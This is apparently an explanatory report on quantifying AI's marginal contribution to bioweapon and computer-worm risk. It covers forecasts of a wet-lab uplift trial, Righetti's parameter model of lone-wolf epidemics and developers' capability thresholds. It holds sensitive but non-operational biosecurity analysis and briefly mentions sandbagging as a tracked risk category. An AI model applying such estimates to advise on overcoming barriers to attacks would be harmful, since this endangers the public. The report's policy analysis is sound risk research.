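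Researchers could reduce the problem by asking about more specific worlds, such as two in which AI systems are equally capable in general but have different virology scores. But the number of combinations soon becomes too large for human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle that many, but when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

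### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The second panel made some forecasts that could soon be checked against a result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The panel had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the share of novices in each group of the trial who would complete all three core tasks.

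| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had been even more optimistic than the panel as a whole. Hong and colleagues cite research on social science experiments, where forecasters also tend to overestimate the effect being tested.

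Chance could account for some of the panel's error. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, five or fewer of the 76 people in the control group would have succeeded about 9% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the error in the forecasts for the AI group. Even if the true rate had been 16%, the superforecasters' median forecast, four or fewer of the 77 people in that group would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time.

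The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both success rates, but not on every measure. Their medians imply that AI would make novices 1.3 times as successful, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' main error was overestimating how well novices would do with or without AI, perhaps because work they do every day seems easier to them than it is.

The ranking of the groups is also uncertain. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters to see how much the medians depended on who took part, the ranking stayed the same more than 75% of the time. This is moderate evidence that superforecasters did better on this trial, but weak evidence that they would do better on another.

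### From laboratory success to an outbreak

The panel also forecast a median 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the paper says that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

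The institute also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded. It slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%, if 25% succeeded, which is five times the control group's rate of 5%. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%.

These medians fit a simple pattern in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on how well novices do in the laboratory, and the rest rises in proportion to their success, starting from 0.1 points when 5% succeed. This gives a total of 0.3% at 5% success, 0.7% at 25% and 1.2% at 50%. Nobody asked the forecasters to divide the risk this way, but their answers look as if they thought about two-thirds of the risk at 5% success came from sources other than novices.

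That would be reasonable, because the definition covers any outbreak that people cause. Leaks from legitimate laboratories and attacks by states would count, even if nobody involved had used AI. The 0.3% therefore covers more than bioterrorism, with or without AI, and a trial with novices should change such a broad forecast only a little. Righetti makes the related point in his post for METR (2026) that the trial directly addresses only one threat model.

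Asking forecasters separately about accidents, states, trained individuals and novices would be better. But the probabilities they gave for each would be even smaller, and people judge small probabilities least reliably.

### Probabilities too small to check

The panel's median does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. When forecasts vary this much, the median and the average can differ greatly. If five forecasters say 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, their median is 0.3% but their average is about 1.3%. Someone with no idea which of the five to trust would have good reason to calculate expected harm from the average, which gives a figure about four times as large as the median does.

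The forecasts moved closer together in the second survey. By then, the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about biology. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence that the group is right.

Experience will not settle the disagreement soon, because the evidence would favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an outbreak. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The Active Site trial was an attempt at such a substitute, but it covered only part of the path to harm.

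How researchers ask the question can also change the answer. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's research, people usually ignore very unlikely events but overestimate their probability when asked about them. In one follow-up survey, members of the public saw examples of unlikely events and answered in odds instead of percentages. Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were roughly a million times lower than before. Forecasters with more practice may be less affected by the format, but a figure like 0.3% might still change with it.

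Very low estimates have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so an estimate is suspect when the argument is much more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning gives a risk of 0.005%, but there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.055%, eleven times the original figure. This is a reason to distrust the lowest forecasts on the panel, though it doesn't show that the highest ones are right.

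Different panels and definitions can produce far larger numbers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a June 2026 study from MIT in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean severe harm to democracy or privacy, or $100 billion in losses, which is a tenth of the damage in the institute's question. The panel also consisted largely of people who work on AI and its governance. The two sets of forecasts therefore can't be compared directly, and quoting either number without its definition will probably mislead people.

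### What accuracy on the trial implies

Giving more weight to the forecasters who predicted the trial best would still leave the risk very uncertain, even if the right answer lay somewhere among their forecasts. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median risk of an outbreak was 0.18% before they knew the results and 0.10% afterwards, so they were somewhat less worried than the rest. But they disagreed widely. Before the results, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference.

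A larger study suggests that accuracy on short-term questions is a poor guide to who is right about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* re-examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known answers. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on those 38 questions and their level of worry about long-term risks were all close to zero.

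The superforecasters may also have done well on the trial partly because they tend to give low estimates. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6%, and AI did reach that level by then. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in that tournament also gave lower estimates of most catastrophic biological risks than specialists did. Expecting little change makes forecasts more accurate when an experiment finds no effect, and makes forecasts of a rare disaster seem accurate until the disaster happens, but it leads to underestimates when progress is fast.

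A forecaster's accuracy on the trial is some evidence of how well they estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone who expected 40% of novices to succeed with AI, and feared an outbreak mainly for that reason, should now be less worried about mid-2025 models. But a forecaster who predicted the trial accurately could still be badly wrong about how many people would attempt an attack, whether anyone would stop them, or how far a disease would spread, because the trial didn't test those beliefs.

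In his post for METR, Righetti writes that the recorded predictions were a useful comparison for the trial's result. Repeating the trial could test the forecasters again. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They have also said how much a larger uplift would worry them. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models, forecasters who kept their estimate at 0.3% would have to explain why they no longer accepted their earlier answer.

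## Quantitative models: from a test result to expected deaths

Righetti models the lone-wolf epidemic described earlier. He builds his estimate in steps, which lets a reader see what a test result would change. A forecaster can give a similar estimate, such as a 0.3% yearly risk of an outbreak, without explaining where the figure came from.

### Six numbers for three groups

The model multiplies six numbers:

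expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people who have a given level of training and could afford to try. L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work in good conditions, with nobody trying to stop them. O is the share of those who would succeed in the real world, where they must obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid detection. R is the share of A who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. In the terms used earlier, A × R is the number of attempts per year, L × O × E is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the harm.

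Righetti does the calculation separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates, and other people who could afford to try, and adds the results. Arrows in the table mark the values he changes when an AI system crosses his thresholds for both laboratory and planning help.

| | Laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
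| L: could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would also succeed in the real world | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
| E: release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Several of Righetti's tables mislabel O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped. His text defines O as a success rate, and gives people with doctorates the higher value because they can more easily pass off their work as legitimate. His results also fit only the definition in the text. If O were the share who fail, the values in the table would give a 2.7% yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, but he reports about 1%.

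### Where the numbers come from

The number of people has the best evidence. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 years rather than a full 45-year working life, because fewer people earned such doctorates in the past and old skills go out of date. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 to extend the figure to the whole world. This gives roughly 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

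Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the experts he interviewed thought most novices could succeed with online resources, while others thought a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty. He therefore used the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, in which respondents estimated how likely people were to succeed after different amounts of effort. For science graduates, the median estimates were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Few attackers would continue for a year, so the average across all attackers is about 1%. The same calculation gives about 11% for people with doctorates. He chose 20%, which is closer to the survey than to the 55–75% that Rose and colleagues gave for highly skilled individuals.

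According to the survey, 85% of the graduates who succeeded would have put in at least six months. To make a large difference, an AI system would therefore have to speed up people who now stop after three to six months. As a check, Righetti looked at error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, and these implied a success rate of only 0.02% for graduates. That figure is now hard to believe, because 6.6% of the control group in the later Active Site trial succeeded at somewhat easier work.

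He had to rely on analogies to estimate the chance of success in the real world. In a database of terrorist plots, 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to acquire a biological agent succeeded, or 21%. Only two of 32 plots to assassinate an American president injured the target, but 18 of 23 elaborate robberies succeeded. He treats the plots against presidents as too pessimistic a guide and the robberies as too optimistic. He also allows for the fact that somebody who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more capable than average at the rest. However, his figure for graduates is inconsistent, at 26% in his results, 33% in his summary and 50% in one sentence of the text. If it were 50% for both graduates and other people, the values in the table would give a yearly chance of about 2% with AI.

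The estimate of how many people would try is the weakest. Righetti counts roughly two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have made one, or 0.01 per million people a year. The rate of attempts on the lives of American presidents is nearer 0.1 per million. His estimate of 0.03 lies between the two, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss many plots. Some specialists told him that the true number of people in the United States who set out to use one well-known toxin is over ten a year, more than 30 times the number of public incidents. Intelligence agencies may be able to improve on Righetti's estimate, but outside researchers probably can't do much better.

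The chance of an epidemic is the hardest estimate for a reader to check because it relies heavily on private conversations. He multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known design could cause an epidemic by a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. The experts and forecasters in the survey were split into two groups on whether such a design exists, so he gives their answers little weight.

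He estimates deaths from the record of natural epidemics, assuming a range from 100,000 to 10 million and an average of 2.5 million. Published data support averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million, these fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a few extreme cases account for most of the average. If he used the average of 300,000 that he cites when explaining his choice of epidemics, his death estimates would fall to about an eighth.

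### What changes when AI crosses the thresholds

The laboratory threshold is a rise of 10 percentage points in graduates' success rate. To test for it, Righetti specifies a trial with 100 graduates, each with $100,000 to spend and a payment for success. The comparison group would have the internet and AI models from 2023, so the baseline would be close to pre-AI. The Active Site trial found no increase of this size for mid-2025 models, so the scenario is still hypothetical.

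He changes more than the trial would measure. Besides raising graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, he doubles the rate for people with doctorates and multiplies the rate for everyone else by ten, assuming that a tool this useful to graduates would help them too. He also doubles the willingness to try among people without doctorates, because better odds may attract more people.

Crossing the planning threshold changes nothing in the table, because Righetti assumes that two effects on O cancel out. AI help with planning should raise O, but the people who get through the laboratory work only because of AI will be less capable on average, which should lower it. The assumption is plausible, but it means the model can't show how much danger the planning help adds by itself. For an AI system that passed only the laboratory test, O should presumably fall.

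His results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are as follows.

| | Baseline | With AI laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than someone with a doctorate. These figures assume no added safeguards. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to find a more dangerous virus, Righetti raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, and the estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year (4,000–985,000).

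### Why the table does not multiply out

Multiplying the baseline values gives a 0.6% yearly chance of an attack by someone with a doctorate, 0.16% for graduates and 0.05% for other people. A fifth of the total is 0.16%, and the same calculation with AI gives 1.1%. Both are close to the reported probabilities, but multiplying the calculated values by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths a year, twice the figures Righetti reports.

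The difference arises because he used a simulation. He gave each parameter a range that he thought 90% likely to contain the true value. A computer then picked a random value from each range, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. His estimate of 2,000 deaths is the median of the results.

Medians and averages differ widely here because the ranges are lopsided. If deaths in an epidemic range from 100,000 to 10 million on the lognormal curve he uses for most parameters, half of the draws are below 1 million, but a few very large ones pull the average up to about 2.5 million. The table lists that average for deaths, but its figure for the share of people with doctorates who are willing to try, 0.3 per million, is a median. Because the table mixes the two, multiplying its figures together gives neither the median nor the average of the simulated results.

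The distinction matters for marginal risk because expected harm is an average. If Righetti's results are roughly lognormal, his medians and ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI. The AI system would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the 12,000 he gets by subtracting the medians. The larger figure is closer to the usual definition but less reliable, because it depends on how far the ranges extend into unprecedented disasters. He warned his reviewers about this with an example in which an overly wide range doubled the expected deaths.

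### Which parameters drive the result

The values in the table also show where the extra risk comes from. Here the changes apply one after another, in the order listed.

| Change | Added yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.31 points |
| Doctorates' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.12 points |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.09 points |
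| Graduates and other people become twice as willing to try | 0.45 points |
| Total | 0.97 points |

A trial would measure only the change in the top row, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Almost half comes from an assumption about motives that no trial could test. These shares depend on the order of the rows, since doubling the willingness to try would add only 0.04 points if nobody's skills had improved. Righetti found the same interaction when he varied the numbers for graduates. The median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when he raised only their laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness, to one per million, but it exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

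AI also changes who accounts for most of the risk. People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, but with AI their share falls to a fifth and graduates account for 60%. These shares depend on the assumption that someone with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try as a graduate, which several reviewers disputed. If both groups were as likely to try as graduates were originally assumed to be, AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.05% to 0.9%. That is a 17-fold increase instead of a sevenfold one, although the number of percentage points added would hardly change.

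E and D, the two parameters with the least checkable evidence and the longest tail, don't affect the sevenfold ratio because they are the same in both scenarios. If epidemics were ten times less likely to follow a release, both probabilities would be ten times lower and the ratio would still be seven. Most of the uncertainty is about how dangerous the world is in either scenario, so the overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

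### The reviewers' estimates

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to replace his numbers with their own. They could then override the model's answer with an overall judgement, see one another's reasons and revise.

| | Baseline | With AI laboratory and planning help |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
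| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers' medians are slightly lower than his, but very close given how wide the ranges are. This agreement supports his estimates less than it would if the reviewers hadn't already seen them in his draft. He had chosen specialists with differing published views, and their answers varied so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people think. Three declined to raise the figure for willingness to try, because they thought doing so was too speculative or their ranges were already wide.

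The six specialists' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The two medians may come from different specialists, so together they may not reflect any one person's view. A coherent estimate requires using the same specialist's answers throughout the model.

### Why the forecasters' answers look different

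The panel that predicted the Active Site trial seemed much less worried by a bad result than Righetti. Its median risk estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when the share of novices who succeeded with AI rose from 5% to 25%, while Righetti's estimate rises sevenfold for a gain of ten points.

The two estimates measure different things. The panel's forecast also covered accidents and attacks by states, but it counted only outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, while the threshold in his model is more than 10,000 deaths. He assumes that AI helps with planning as well and that nobody has added safeguards, while the panel forecast the world as they expected it to be. AI adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk in the panel's forecast and 0.9 in his model, so the absolute gap is smaller than the ratios suggest.

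Righetti instead compares his result with the institute's earlier survey. In that survey, the scenario he considers closest to his own raised the median risk from 0.3% to about 2%, almost the same ratio as in his model. But he took some of his parameters from the same survey, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

### A general method

Righetti linked one hypothetical trial result to one estimate of risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, wanted a method that developers could apply to any severe risk and update whenever a model gets a new test score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025, describes the method in six steps. Since nobody can model every possible attack, the analyst first picks scenarios (combinations of actor, target and method) that represent the rest.

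Next, the analyst divides each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The analyst estimates these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline. The fourth step is to choose indicators, such as benchmark scores or trial results, that could show how much AI changes each number.

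Experts then estimate the change that a given score implies. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, first alone and then again after seeing and discussing the others' answers. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well, so SaferAI also experiments with using language models as substitute experts, after comparing the models' answers with those of humans.

In the last step, a computer samples from everyone's ranges, much as Righetti's simulation did, and combines the samples into a range for the total risk. A Bayesian network can account for links between the stages of an attack. It is a diagram of events in which the chance of each event depends on the outcomes of the events leading to it, so an attacker who has passed a hard stage can have better odds at the next.

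The method could produce a statement such as "a model that scores above this level will probably add over $1 billion a year in damage", which would be far more useful to a regulator than the score alone. But the statement would also have every weakness of the test, because the experts are guessing what a score means for real attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* doesn't claim to cover gradual harms such as disruption of the labour market, where no single chain of events leads to the damage.

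SaferAI has tested the method most thoroughly on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, it built nine models, using scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators. The estimates suggested that AI would help attackers succeed more often, work faster and reach a wider range of targets, though the source of the gain differed between kinds of attack. These estimates come from experts' judgments of what AI would do, not from measurements of real attacks.

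### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, used a similar approach for worms that destroy or lock up data. They had a record of large attacks to draw on, which biology lacks. They estimate that, of two worms released in 2017, WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worse versions could have done about $100 billion.

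The record also contains evidence about the main barrier. Both worms broke into software using exceptionally powerful methods that the US National Security Agency had developed. These were leaked in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing such "elite exploits" is much harder than the rest of the work, and most of the experts they surveyed agreed. If so, this threat has one dominant barrier, unlike the biological threat, for which biologists described several moderate ones to Righetti. A test of the ability to develop elite exploits would then be very informative.

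They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to imagine a study in which AI let 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, and to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The step-by-step model gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counted only the first major attack.

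Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti argue that many people would use such a capability, since individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005. But those worms were easier to make. The two big attacks that followed the 2017 leak are generally blamed on states, so the leak is better evidence about the technical barrier than about how many individuals would try.

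The forecasts of AI progress soon looked too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach the study's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Anthropic then developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at this work than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti don't think the threshold has been met, because Anthropic hasn't publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that a version without them would meet it. The damage estimate assumed that AI had the capability, so it can still be useful even though the predicted date was probably wrong.

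### The dispute over putting numbers on it

Critics object that such models seem more precise than they are. An estimate of 14,000 deaths a year looks like a measurement, and people will repeat it without the range of 1,200 to 305,000. Small differences of opinion also change the result greatly when a model multiplies many guesses. If an attack has ten steps and one analyst gives each a 50% chance of success while another gives each 70%, the first gets an overall chance of 0.1% and the second 2.8%. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. He also warned his reviewers that people tend to underestimate the overall probability when they multiply those of many steps, because they forget that the steps are linked.

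Another objection is that attackers adapt. Engineers developed these methods for machines, but terrorists compare their options and can change plans when defences improve. Suppose that one route to an attack has a 2% chance of success and another has 1.5%. If better defences cut the first to 0.5%, a model of that route alone will show a 75% fall in risk. But if attackers switch to the other route, the risk falls by only 25%. Righetti's baseline partly reflects such choices, because many would-be attackers prefer a bomb, but his model doesn't include their response to a new defence.

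The most serious objection to these models is that nobody can check their estimates. An airliner's designers can test its parts, and aircraft fly enough hours to reveal a bad estimate. SaferAI cites the American rule that a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours as an example of what numbers make possible. The rule is a poor precedent for bioterrorism, because decades without an epidemic caused by terrorists are consistent with very different levels of risk. Cyber models should be easier to check. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, that would be evidence against it.

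Defenders reply that people who avoid numbers still make the same assumptions, only less visibly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a figure. The mislabelled parameter in Righetti's tables supports this argument, because a reader can find the error by multiplying and can work out how much of the result depends on the doubled willingness to try. A written judgement that AI would "substantially increase" the risk would have hidden both the error and the effect of that assumption.

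Reporting ranges partly addresses the complaint about precision. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude guides, and they also asked respondents for direct estimates in case the step-by-step model was wrong. But a range helps only if it is wide enough, and a simulation's range doesn't account for possibilities that the modeller left out. For this reason, much of the literature that Righetti reviews recommends combining numbers with a written account of the threat.

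The models are more reliable when they compare scenarios than when they give a total, because some of the uncertain numbers are the same in both scenarios. They can also show which research would help most. For example, a larger trial could narrow the range for graduates' laboratory success, which now runs from 0.1% to 4%. But researchers would learn almost nothing from it about how many people want to cause an epidemic, where the range for each group is at least as wide.

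## How developers and governments turn the evidence into thresholds

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can narrow ranges as wide as Righetti's. If a company had promised not to release any model that would cause more than 10,000 expected deaths a year, his estimate could be used to argue for or against release, because his range with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000. Most developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do and add safeguards when it reaches them.

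*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds because estimates of risk are still unreliable. A developer can also test a model's capabilities before release, but it can't test how many people want to start an epidemic. Setting a capability threshold still involves a judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide how much help is "significant".

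### The thresholds compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its safety reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". The table shows the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the company's September 2025 framework.

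| Threshold | Who gets the help | Degree of help | Baseline | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe | Not stated | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempt users, and security against theft of the model |
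| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates | Replaces a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | The tools of 2021 | Safeguards before deployment |
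| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | Not stated | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Existing tools | Stronger security, and a review of safeguards before deployment |

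Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds. The lower one concerns novices and known weapons, and the upper one concerns skilled people and new weapons. OpenAI describes High capability, its lower threshold, as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability, its upper threshold, as opening unprecedented ones.

The two-year gap between the stated baselines probably matters little, because they differ only in the help that models such as GPT-4 could give, and the first trials found no significant effect from that help. Both baselines are fixed, so a competitor's release doesn't raise them, although some companies have separate clauses about competitors.

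Google DeepMind's threshold is worded closest to the definition of marginal risk, because it refers to added expected harm. This makes the threshold harder to apply, because a trial can't measure added harm. The company uses early-warning tests with alert levels below the threshold, which gives it time to prepare safeguards.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. With Righetti's figure of 20 million science graduates, that could mean 2,000 people or 20 million. A developer could set a more specific threshold, such as Righetti's, which is a rise of 10 percentage points in laboratory success.

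CB-2 is more precise about the actor. Anthropic says that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds, and that the team should be realistic for real attackers. But the threshold depends on whether a model can replace a scarce expert, so it could miss a model that greatly speeds up a programme that already has such an expert. Anthropic's investigations found working scientists using Claude, some in state-supported programmes. Its March 2025 policy had included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes.

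Anthropic last changed the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, to match the threat model more closely, so its verdicts on models from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's definitions may also change soon. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. When OpenAI assessed its Astra model the following month, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

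### Safeguards a company promises and safeguards it recommends

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on detecting them early. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers.

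Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. That may be true, but without such a promise, crossing CB-2 would not by itself oblige the company to stop.

Besides setting thresholds, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the company's threat models and the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can select members of its board.

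OpenAI's framework has a similar second stage. Once a model reaches High, the company considers how likely severe harm would be in actual use, with safeguards in place. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until those safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

### How OpenAI decides which risks to track

Before OpenAI sets a threshold, it decides whether a danger belongs in its risk framework. AINews lists five criteria for this decision: whether the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and immediate. A capability must meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

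A risk is plausible if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. It is measurable if the company can build tests that track the capability. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy once it starts.

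Help for novices with biological weapons fits these criteria reasonably well. An analyst can describe the steps, test some of the skills and point to an outcome that novices have never achieved. The "net new" criterion applies the idea of marginal risk to a whole category of harm before anyone tests a particular model. Help for novices would not meet this criterion if they could already start epidemics with a search engine and ordinary laboratory equipment.

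The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend, because a danger can be serious even if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of research categories, such as nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. But the framework sets no High or Critical thresholds for these categories, so a serious but poorly understood risk can go without one.

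### How Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification was unsurprising, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had put that model in the same category three weeks earlier, and Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly across the company's tests.

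Anthropic based the second half on the same comparison. It had found several weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on them. It concluded that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts. Finding out which tests decided the judgement therefore requires looking at the evidence on Mythos 5.1.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic relied mainly on evidence from red-teaming exercises, in which experts and non-experts tried to use the model as an attacker might. The model lacked strategic judgement, did not produce expert-level ideas and gave badly calibrated technical guidance. Automated tests had a smaller role. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May.

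Exercises with people suit this threshold because a written test with fixed answers can't easily show whether a model chooses a sensible research direction or recognises that an idea is old. But the results depend on who took part and how graders interpret the work. Anthropic held its verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and both the verdict and the uncertainty carry over to Opus 5.5.

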